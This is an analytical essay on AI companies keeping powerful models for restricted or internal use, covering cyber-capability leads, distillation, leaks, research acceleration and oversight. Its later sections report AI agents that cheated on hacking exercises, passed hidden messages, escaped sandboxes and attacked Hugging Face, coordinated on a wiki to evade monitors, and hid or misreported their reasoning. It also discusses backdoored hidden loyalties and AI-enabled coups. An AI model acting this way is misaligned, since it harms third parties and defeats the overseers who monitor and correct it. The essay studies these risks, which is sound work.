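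The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three months. The attack on HAWK cost about $100,000 in usage fees. If the cost of such discoveries fell at the same rate, repeating it would cost about $7,700 after one year and $590 after two. At that rate, someone with 1/k of the original budget would have to wait log k / log 13 years, which is about 22 months for a hundredth of the budget.

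That calculation depends on original research getting cheaper as fast as answering benchmark questions does, which nobody has shown. Developers train their models for the kinds of questions that appear in benchmarks, while a new attack on encryption may need an idea that cheaper models never produce. The calculation also depends on somebody selling or publishing a capable enough model. The rates vary widely even among benchmarks. Answering the questions in Epoch AI's example, a test of PhD-level science, became about 750 times cheaper in less than 18 months, a much faster drop than average.

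The estimate also leaves out the saving that comes from knowing, as Bostrom noted, that a discovery is possible at all.

For the leader, the performance effect is just as large. At the same rate of decline, $100,000 would buy after two years what cost $16.9 million at the start. A company with the best models and a large budget can therefore keep making discoveries that others cannot yet afford, even as its earlier ones become affordable to a graduate student. This helps defenders only if the leader fixes what each discovery exposes before others can afford to repeat it.

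### Open-weight models catch up

The clearest test of Anthropic's lead came in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained it to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable's classifiers may have lowered Fable's score by passing cybersecurity requests to an older model.

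Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had refused to sell. Lbath and colleagues report that the task was to write complete exploits for flaws in browser engines. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference too small to tell the models apart.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. That month, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) predicted a widely available open version within a year, based on researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail by six to nine months. It took about two months, at least on this task.

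Estimates of the lag depend on what people compare. The figures below come from Lbath and colleagues.

| Comparison | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Release of GLM-5.3 and first partner access to Mythos Preview | 4 months |
| Scores on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |
| First documented case of finding real flaws unaided, with most reports correct | About 10 months |
| The same, with about nine in ten reports correct | About 14 months |

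The two longest figures are upper limits because somebody first has to use a new model on real software and publish the results. The shortest compares a single pair of models, and the eight-month figure has a range of roughly five to ten months. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months. A reasonable guess is that the public gets a restricted cybersecurity capability between four months and a year after its first partners do.

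Anthropic and its partners kept part of their lead. By early November, only restricted systems had shown they could reliably find flaws in code that experts had spent years searching. This is probably the most valuable skill, since such code runs much of the internet.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai also gave vetted security partners early access to test its model, but only for two weeks before it published the weights. Baptista and Chen reported that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and trained the model to refuse malicious ones. Critics replied that such safeguards are hard to enforce once people can download and alter the model. Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted access.

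Whether a lead of four months to a year is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers. In every year since 2016, the makers took a median of 96 to 119 days to release a fix. A company that learned of a flaw in April could therefore just about fix it before GLM-5.3 arrived, if it received only a few such reports.

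Many open-source projects received large numbers of flaw reports. By 2 November, maintainers had fixed 464 of the 1,871 flaws that Anthropic had reported after an outside firm's review, a higher share than in May. They had fixed 165 of another 3,216 that Anthropic had sent them directly. Thousands of flaws remained open to anyone who could find them with a downloaded model. Companies that scanned their own code did much better, and three released fixes at many times their earlier rate.

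The Stimson Center concludes that restricting access works only in the short term, and that governments should put more of their effort into patching and resilience. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. The repair figures support both points, since the restriction gave several months for repairs but most open-source maintainers lacked the staff to use them.

### Copying from outputs and from repairs

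A rival can distil a model without its weights by training on enough of its answers. It can buy access openly, obtain it through a reseller or use stolen accounts.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it in talks as a standard technique.

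One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies could lengthen their lead considerably by policing their customers, but they would gain much less if distillation is only one of several factors.

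GLM-5.3 is some evidence for the second view. Z.ai matched Mythos Preview on exploits within four months, though Anthropic had offered that model only to approved organisations. Z.ai's engineers could have learned something from Fable 5, which went on public sale in June, but Anthropic had built it to resist distillation, and it was unavailable for 19 days. Much of GLM-5.3's skill with exploits probably came from the practice on cyber tasks that Axios described.

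Users normally got a notice when an older model answered in Fable's place. According to the Stimson Center, Anthropic at first gave no notice when it suspected distillation, and researchers accused it of misleading users. Anthropic apologised and made its safeguards against distillation visible two days after launch.

Rivals can distil a model only from the outputs its customers can see. If a developer uses a model only internally, outsiders cannot collect its outputs, which gives the developer another reason not to release it. Rivals can then obtain the capability mainly by rediscovering it or stealing it.

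Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its published patch, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. Lbath and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview turned public patches into working browser exploits within hours. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six versions of Firefox from information that was public when each version came out. A flaw that defenders have kept secret for months can therefore be exploited on the day they publish the patch, and attackers can keep using it against anyone who has not installed the update. Bagnall argues that this makes it more important for everyone to release their patches simultaneously, at least where the concern is unskilled opportunists.

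### Theft and leaks

An outsider might get access to a restricted model through any of its approved users. Suppose each organisation on an access list has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in. With 50 organisations, roughly the size of Anthropic's first list, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. With 200, roughly the number after the June expansion, it is 87%. Nobody has measured the true rate, and the failures may not be independent, but the overall risk rises quickly as the list grows, even if every member is careful.

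OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that unauthorised users reached the restricted model through a third-party contractor. The OECD classed the event as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm. There is no indication that the users took the weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access, but they would still know about any flaws they had already found.

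Intelligence agencies are more experienced at keeping secrets, but they lose them too. The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue, which let an attacker take control of a computer over a network. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft. In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The agency then warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April.

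Millions of computers still lacked the repair. On 12 May, someone released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread by itself, encrypting files and demanding payment. It reached about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel operations. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It combined EternalBlue with stolen passwords and destroyed data at companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk. Both governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion.

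If those governments were right, North Korea and Russia both used an American secret without having to discover it themselves. The NSA may well have judged correctly that its rivals were unlikely to find the flaw on their own, but that did not help once somebody had taken the whole collection. Herr and colleagues point out that outsiders had previously found and patched only one of five serious flaws in the leaked collection, although they warn against drawing conclusions from so few.

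The NSA learned of its loss because the thieves advertised what they had stolen. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model's weights, or a file describing weaknesses in encryption, would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Holders can therefore wrongly believe for years that they are still ahead, and they may delay fixing a weakness as a result.

As in Commey's model, each additional way for others to obtain a secret shortens the time it stays exclusive. If a secret has a 12.7% chance of being rediscovered each year and, for illustration, a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that it is still exclusive after t years is (0.873 × 0.95)^t, or 39% after five years. Giving more people access raises the risk of theft, but it may also speed up repairs, after which the secret matters less.

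### Silence as a clue

A rival can sometimes learn that a secret exists because others stop publishing. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause, and published the result in an American journal. Early in 1942 Flerov, then serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response and almost nothing new on fission. The leading American physicists in the field had stopped publishing.

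Flerov concluded that the United States was working secretly on an atomic bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back their fission papers, mainly to keep them from Germany. Flerov did not get their data, but he learned that they thought a bomb was worth hiding.

Historians disagree about how much Flerov's letter mattered. Soviet spies had already sent Moscow details of Britain's bomb research, and Stalin approved a small programme later in 1942. Still, Flerov needed only a library to work out that fission research had gone secret, and an intelligence service can now do the same search across every journal and company website in an afternoon.

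Officials have announced that the AI companies have encryption findings, so the existence of those findings is no longer secret. But outsiders could still get hints about which algorithms are weak if one company suddenly stopped publishing papers on a particular cipher, or if a few well-known cryptographers stopped appearing at conferences. The companies could avoid a noticeable gap in their papers by continuing to publish harmless work on the same subjects, as long as they can tell in advance which work is harmless.

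## What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

The public gets a restricted cybersecurity capability perhaps four months to a year after its first users do. The value of that lead depends on how the holder uses it. The table lists the main ways a holder could gain from a capability that others lack.

| Use of a withheld capability | What the holder needs | What could stop it | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
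| Faster AI research | A model that is good at research, and computers for experiments | Too little computing power, ideas that get harder to find, a compulsory delay before internal use | Yes, at Anthropic |
| Cyber operations | A model without its safeguards, and targets with unrepaired flaws | Repairs, defenders with equally good models, criminal law | Reportedly, at the NSA |
| Surveillance | Other people's data, and a model to read it | Limits on collecting data, a developer's refusal | Not publicly shown with a withheld model |
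| Trading | A finding that will move a price once it is public | Insider-trading law, early disclosure | Yes with flaws that people found; no known case with AI findings |
| Bargaining | Something others want and cannot get elsewhere | A rival supplier, an open-weight model | Yes |
| Seizing power | AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials | People who refuse, other holders with equally good AI | No |

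### Faster research behind closed doors

AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers at an AI company. A model that can do part of their job may therefore be worth more to its developer than to any customer, and selling access to it also helps competitors. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies would therefore increasingly keep their best models for internal deployment. Each company would use its model to build a better one, and the leader would pull further ahead.

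Companies have used models privately for months at a time. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

Stix and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how much AI assistance could speed up AI research. Each year, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to about a third, so efficiency after t years is about 3^t times what it was. If AI assistance raised that to 9^t, the company would make a year's usual progress in six months, because 9^t = 3 when t = ½. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but in the more usual sense the rate doubles, since each step takes half as long.

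Stix and colleagues also concluded that AI could rapidly improve itself inside a company without "any externally visible warning shots". Outsiders can normally follow progress by trying released models, or by watching companies buy chips and build data centres. But they can't try a model that stays inside the company, and companies can improve their algorithms without building new data centres.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

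By autumn 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied internal test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, close to the hypothetical case of 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

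To double overall progress, the researchers themselves have to speed up by much more than double, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If only algorithmic progress accelerates, it has to become perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total.

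Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers now need to be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI, and staff report a speedup of about twelve times.

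| What the figure describes | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's progress compared with its earlier pace | About 2 times |
| The same, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Researchers' speed, by Cotra's calculation | About 10 times |
| Researchers' speed, by their own account | About 12 times |

The last two figures are surprisingly close, but neither is firm. Cotra's changes a good deal if experiments matter more or less than she assumed, and people can easily overestimate how much a new tool helps them. METR's own estimate is based mostly on tasks with clear right answers, which much research lacks.

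What insiders can do is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable motive, since publishing methods for faster AI research is itself dangerous, but the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusion and little of the basis for it.

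In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also considered it plausible that the true overall figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

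The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that AI plausibly caused. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra thinks it had already met that threshold by then.

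Outsiders learned of the acceleration because Anthropic chose to tell them, and Anthropic decided how much detail to give. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and the company invited METR in. METR's measurement covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether a competitor is moving faster.

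The advantage could soon be much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved up their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relying heavily on METR's findings. They now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The first company to have it could add researchers by running more copies, while a competitor would still have to hire people.

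A compulsory delay would reduce that advantage a little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can be used to help build its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks.

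### Hacking and surveillance

A holder that knows of thousands of unpatched flaws could break into many computers before their owners know they are at risk. The NSA's reported use of Mythos is the clearest public example of anyone using a withheld model to prepare attacks. The agency had several things an AI company lacks, including analysts who know what to look for inside foreign networks and legal authority to break into them. Without that authority, an Anthropic engineer who did the same would be committing a crime.

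However, the safeguards that restrain customers may not restrain that engineer. Developers commonly experiment with what Stix and colleagues call "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. They have good reason to, since nobody can measure how dangerous a model is if it refuses to answer. But only the company's own access rules and logs guard against a rogue employee misusing such a model, and outsiders usually can't inspect either.

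Surveillance depends much less on having a secret model. It used to be limited by the number of people available to read and listen, which is why East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff in a country of some 16 million. Models on public sale can already read and summarise messages in bulk, so a government that has the messages needs no exclusive capability. Data is now scarcer than the means to analyse it. A developer's refusal to help, like the one over which Anthropic lost its Defense Department contract, limits surveillance only if other suppliers refuse too or the government cannot run an open-weight model itself.

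### Trading on findings before they are public

In 2016 a small security company, MedSec, found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. It took the findings to an investment firm, Muddy Waters, before telling the manufacturer. Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude's shares and then published a report on the flaws, and the shares fell about 5% that day. MedSec's pay depended partly on how well the bet did.

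Findings by AI could move far more money. The NSA's warning about encryption in December 2026 moved the prices of Bitcoin and cybersecurity shares. Anyone who had known since the summer could have bet on those moves, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

A trader would have needed to know only that an announcement was coming, not the method or even the names of the weak algorithms. Many more people knew it was coming than could have broken any encryption, including officials, companies that the government had briefed and perhaps some academics. Each extra month of secrecy gives such people another month to trade, and disclosure ends the opportunity at once.

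American law forbids employees to trade on information they have a duty to keep confidential. In 2024 a California jury applied this to a man who used news about his own employer to trade in another company's shares. The case is relevant to AI companies because their discoveries will mostly move other companies' share prices. The law is less useful when the company itself trades, because a company that owns a discovery may owe nobody a duty to keep it confidential. MedSec and Muddy Waters relied on much the same position.

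### Bargaining over access

Bargaining is the route with the most evidence. In June, the government had the power to block two models, and Anthropic had models the government wanted to see early. By the end of the month, the controls were gone and Anthropic had promised officials earlier access, staff and computing power. Stix and colleagues had recommended a similar but friendlier trade, in which companies tell governments about their internal models and get energy supplies and better security in return.

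Customers have less to offer, so a hospital that wants Mythos accepts Anthropic's identity checks, its storage of traffic and its right to end access. How much a developer can demand depends on what alternatives the customer has. Once the Chinese company Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, a customer who wanted only to write browser exploits could run it without anyone's permission.

A company could keep its bargaining power longer by selling what a model produces instead of access to the model. Mills reports that some people see this as a solution for the most powerful systems, with the model kept inside the company and outsiders getting products for business, science and mathematics. Customers could not then easily distil the model or discover everything it can do. They might also have to compete with their supplier. Stix and colleagues warn that a company staffed mainly by AI could outcompete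 human businesses in almost any industry it chose to enter. So far this is only an argument, and both leading companies still earn money by selling access to models.

### Seizing power with fewer people

A ruler needs soldiers who obey orders, officials who carry out policies and technicians who keep the telephones working, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

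Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove a check on coups by doing the work of people who might refuse to take part. Suppose, for example, that a plot needs ten people and each independently has a one-half chance of agreeing. The chance that all ten agree is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. If AI replaces eight of them, the chance rises to 0.5^2, or one in four.

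Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of state and military commanders as well as the leaders of AI companies. In the most overt scenario they describe, a head of state replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Institutions could see this happening and might stop it.

Hidden loyalties would be harder to stop. A few people inside a developer could train a model to behave normally for its users while secretly advancing the insiders' interests. An army might then buy it, test it and find nothing wrong. If the model also helps to train later models, it could pass the loyalty on, so one act of tampering might compromise a whole line of systems. Stix and colleagues describe how a single employee could create the same danger by altering training data.

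There is one crude precedent for an AI system that favoured its owner. For a time in early 2025, the chatbot Grok 3 ran with an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk owns xAI, which makes Grok, and an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed that the instruction was real. Users could get the chatbot to repeat the instruction because it was a line of text, but a loyalty trained into the weights would leave no such text to find.

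Exclusive access makes both dangers worse. If one group's AI is far ahead, that group can plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else, and nobody else has AI good enough to detect or resist what it is planning. In one scenario, the plotters hack into autonomous military systems, disable some and take over others. Mythos made the hacking more believable than it was when Davidson and colleagues wrote. The rest of the scenario depends on armies relying heavily on autonomous weapons, and most soldiers are still human.

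A company's leaders would face other obstacles too. They have no army, their data centres need outside electricity, and a suspicious government could send police. Their own AI might refuse to help, or might have aims of its own once they had removed everyone who could check it. The argument is much stronger for a head of state, who already commands the police and may need AI only to replace officials who would object. In both cases, the danger grows as the plotters' AI gets further ahead of everyone else's, and the most likely way to get that lead is to accelerate research in secret.

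### Should the strongest models stay inside?

In November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Mills that researchers had struggled to contain or control these models in internal tests, and that some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. One idea between these positions was to deploy future frontier models only internally.

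Keeping a model internal has advantages. Strangers cannot trick it into helping with a weapon, and foreign companies cannot train their own models on its answers. If a safeguard fails, the company can switch off the model without cutting off millions of customers.

Patel argues that if a company does not trust a model enough to let the public use it, it should trust it even less to build the next model. He compares withholding a model but using it for this work to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. In his view, a company must solve every problem that a public release would require it to solve before it lets the model work on its successor.

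That last claim is too strong. A public model is used by millions of people, some of whom want to build weapons, while an internal one is used mostly by employees the company has vetted. A company could reasonably keep a well-behaved model internal because outsiders might misuse it. But the employees in Mills's account were worried about controlling the models themselves, and Patel's argument is hard to answer on that point. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", and "us" would include the company's own staff. Anthropic's spokesperson partly agreed, telling her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

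Patel also expects companies to drift towards internal use without deciding to. Releasing a model means building classifiers and user interfaces, arranging secure hosting with cloud companies, and training the model for tasks that don't help AI research, such as making slides. This work takes time away from building the next model. As research accelerates, the same delay also leaves public models further behind. If progress doubles in speed, keeping a model internal for six months creates as large a gap as a full year would have before.

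His proposed rule would require 90 days of public use before a model may build its successor. He would allow the public version to refuse advanced AI research, so that rivals could not use it to catch up. Insiders would therefore keep the use that is probably worth most to them. Outsiders would get a chance to see roughly how capable the model is and to find faults its developer had missed.

Insiders would also gain legal protection. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most obligations begin when a company releases a system, so companies have to disclose very little about what they use internally. But regulators may have more power than they have used so far. Stix and colleagues examined over 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could be read to include internal use in most of them.

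### The case for fewer holders

The arguments so far count against letting a few people hold a capability alone. The case for it starts with *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), a paper by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon everyone knows the details.

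The unilateralist's curse can affect well-meaning people like that scientist because any member of the group can act alone. The group's behaviour therefore depends on whoever is most optimistic about acting, and that person is likely to be mistaken. A larger group contains more extreme opinions, so somebody is more likely to act even if the average member judges well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, for example by taking a vote and following the majority.

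The same arithmetic applies to people who mean harm. If n independent holders each have a probability p of misusing a capability in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2%, that chance is 6% with three holders, 45% with 30, and 99.8% with 300. Publishing a model's weights makes n very large, and some of the new holders will be criminals whose p is far above 2%.

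The formula measures only whether misuse happens, so it counts a stolen bank password the same as a stolen election. By that measure, the best number of holders is always the smallest. Suppose each of three powerful holders could do $100 billion of damage, while each of 300 small ones could do $100 million.

| | 3 powerful holders | 300 small holders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given holder misuses it in a year | 2% | 2% |
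| Chance that at least one does | 6% | 99.8% |
| Damage from each misuse | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Expected damage in a year | $6 billion | $600 million |

The small holders are almost certain to cause harm, but the expected damage from the powerful ones is ten times greater. Expected damage is n × p × the damage from each misuse. With these values of n and p, the two groups would be equally dangerous if a powerful holder could do 100 times as much damage as a small one. An argument about the number of holders is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how much damage each could do, though these figures are invented and are not evidence about real AI companies.

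Even expected damage understates how much a government takeover differs from many small attacks. People can usually recover from a hundred small attacks and learn to prevent the next ones, but a group that has taken over a government can stop anyone from undoing the takeover.

The assumptions about p could also be wrong in either direction. A developer can vet three holders much more carefully than 300, which lowers p for the few. But the few have more to gain from misuse, and they may not be independent, since one government could pressure all of them at once.

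For some capabilities, the damage a holder can do also depends on who else has them. This isn't true of a method for making a pandemic virus. Someone who has one is just as dangerous if a thousand others have it too, because their having it protects nobody, so the fewer holders the better. Coup plotters, however, get their advantage from being ahead of everyone who might resist, and that advantage shrinks as other companies, courts and armies get equally good AI. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend giving several parties access to the most powerful capabilities. The advantages in research, trading and bargaining also disappear once enough others have the same capabilities.

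Hacking falls between the two. Each new attacker adds danger, though new defenders can limit the damage by repairing flaws. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the defenders work, and in 2026 big software companies worked much faster than volunteers.

Counting each company as one holder also obscures its choice of which staff can use the model. Stix and colleagues distinguish companies that let all their staff use an internal model from those that limit it to certain teams or a few executives. Limiting access to five executives means fewer people could misuse the model alone, but also that fewer engineers might notice what the executives were doing with it and refuse to help.

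## What secrecy does to safety research and oversight

Keeping a model inside the company stops outsiders from misusing it, but protects much less against dangers that come from the model itself, because the staff still run it. An internal model writes and executes code, often on the same network as the company's other research, and its developers may switch off the safeguards that customers get. Only the staff can test it, repeat a surprising result or notice that something has gone wrong.

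An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility "covers how we use models ourselves, not only what we release."

Outsiders had some evidence of the problem by spring. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not yet make such a deployment hard to shut down, but expected them to be able to within months.

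Limited internal use can also be a sensible way to test a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways once a few employees began using it. OpenAI's earlier tests had missed these failures, so it paused access and built new tests based on the failures. It published the account on 20 July, the day its security staff realised that other OpenAI models had broken into another company.

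### The Hugging Face intrusion

The autonomous agent that Hugging Face reported in July was really about 700 agents, all run by OpenAI. About 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to the public.

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The company intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some may have no solution. Agents stuck on these exercises looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

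| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet | One team at OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service | Security staff, who do not grasp what the May activity meant |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, but not whose agents they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public, without the name of the model |
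| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public | Everyone, in outline |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | Everyone, including about the signs in May |

OpenAI acknowledged its part about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs and five days after the victim went public. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

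Deliberate secrecy explains only part of this delay. In July OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible, and the warning from May had not reached the people who needed it. Any developer that tests a model before release could make the same mistakes.

OpenAI protected the internal model less well than its products. When it later repeated the exercises with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It monitored agents' written reasoning in many training runs and in most employees' coding agents, but not in these tests. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

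OpenAI had to switch off refusals to measure how well the models could hack, but it could have kept the monitoring on, because a monitor can raise an alarm without changing what the model tries.

Giving outsiders access also has risks. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was still developing had hacked another organisation's system (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). The model had reached the internet because an independent testing company had misconfigured its test.

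### The wiki and the September pause

At the end of August two researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, searched the internet for signs of AI agents acting without permission. They told Reuters they had found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers. The agents had used it as a message board for about two months, swapping advice on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. Many had been assigned ordinary web searches, which makes it harder to blame the behaviour on hacking exercises.

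OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks, according to Satter, a Reuters journalist. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters published its story. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

OpenAI's spokesperson argued that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and did not belong in a report about it. The report was about Hugging Face, but anyone trying to understand the intrusion would have wanted to know that agents had behaved similarly elsewhere, on harmless tasks. After the intrusion, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, wrote that OpenAI had refused to answer.

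The people whose sites the agents used also heard late, or not at all. Reuters later reported at least ten more affected sites. Helmut Leitner, a retired programmer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected sites, said OpenAI had not contacted him. DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

OpenAI disclosed the next serious incident much faster. On 20 September, an internal research model reached a public chatbot service during a training run, although OpenAI had meant it to search only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI had written a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the training was safe enough to run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would notice if it did. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026)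 reported that the kill switch also failed.

OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until 1 October. It had published its account by 27 September, a week after the incident. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer allow frontier models live internet access during training.

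The pause was a costly response to a model that OpenAI was not selling. It is also some evidence that companies will not always hide such failures, though by then OpenAI had faced several weeks of criticism for hiding one.

### How much outsiders can see

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by a Stanford-led team, scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their products. In the 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The 2024 average was 58, but the researchers then changed the questions and some of the companies they scored, so the drop overstates how much disclosure has declined.

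The index scores each company on a flagship model it has released. A company could therefore earn full marks while keeping a much more powerful model secret, so the scores are best read as an upper limit on what outsiders know.

Companies have also published less research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper exposing vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind replied that the company does not block papers on security vulnerabilities and gives other companies time to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

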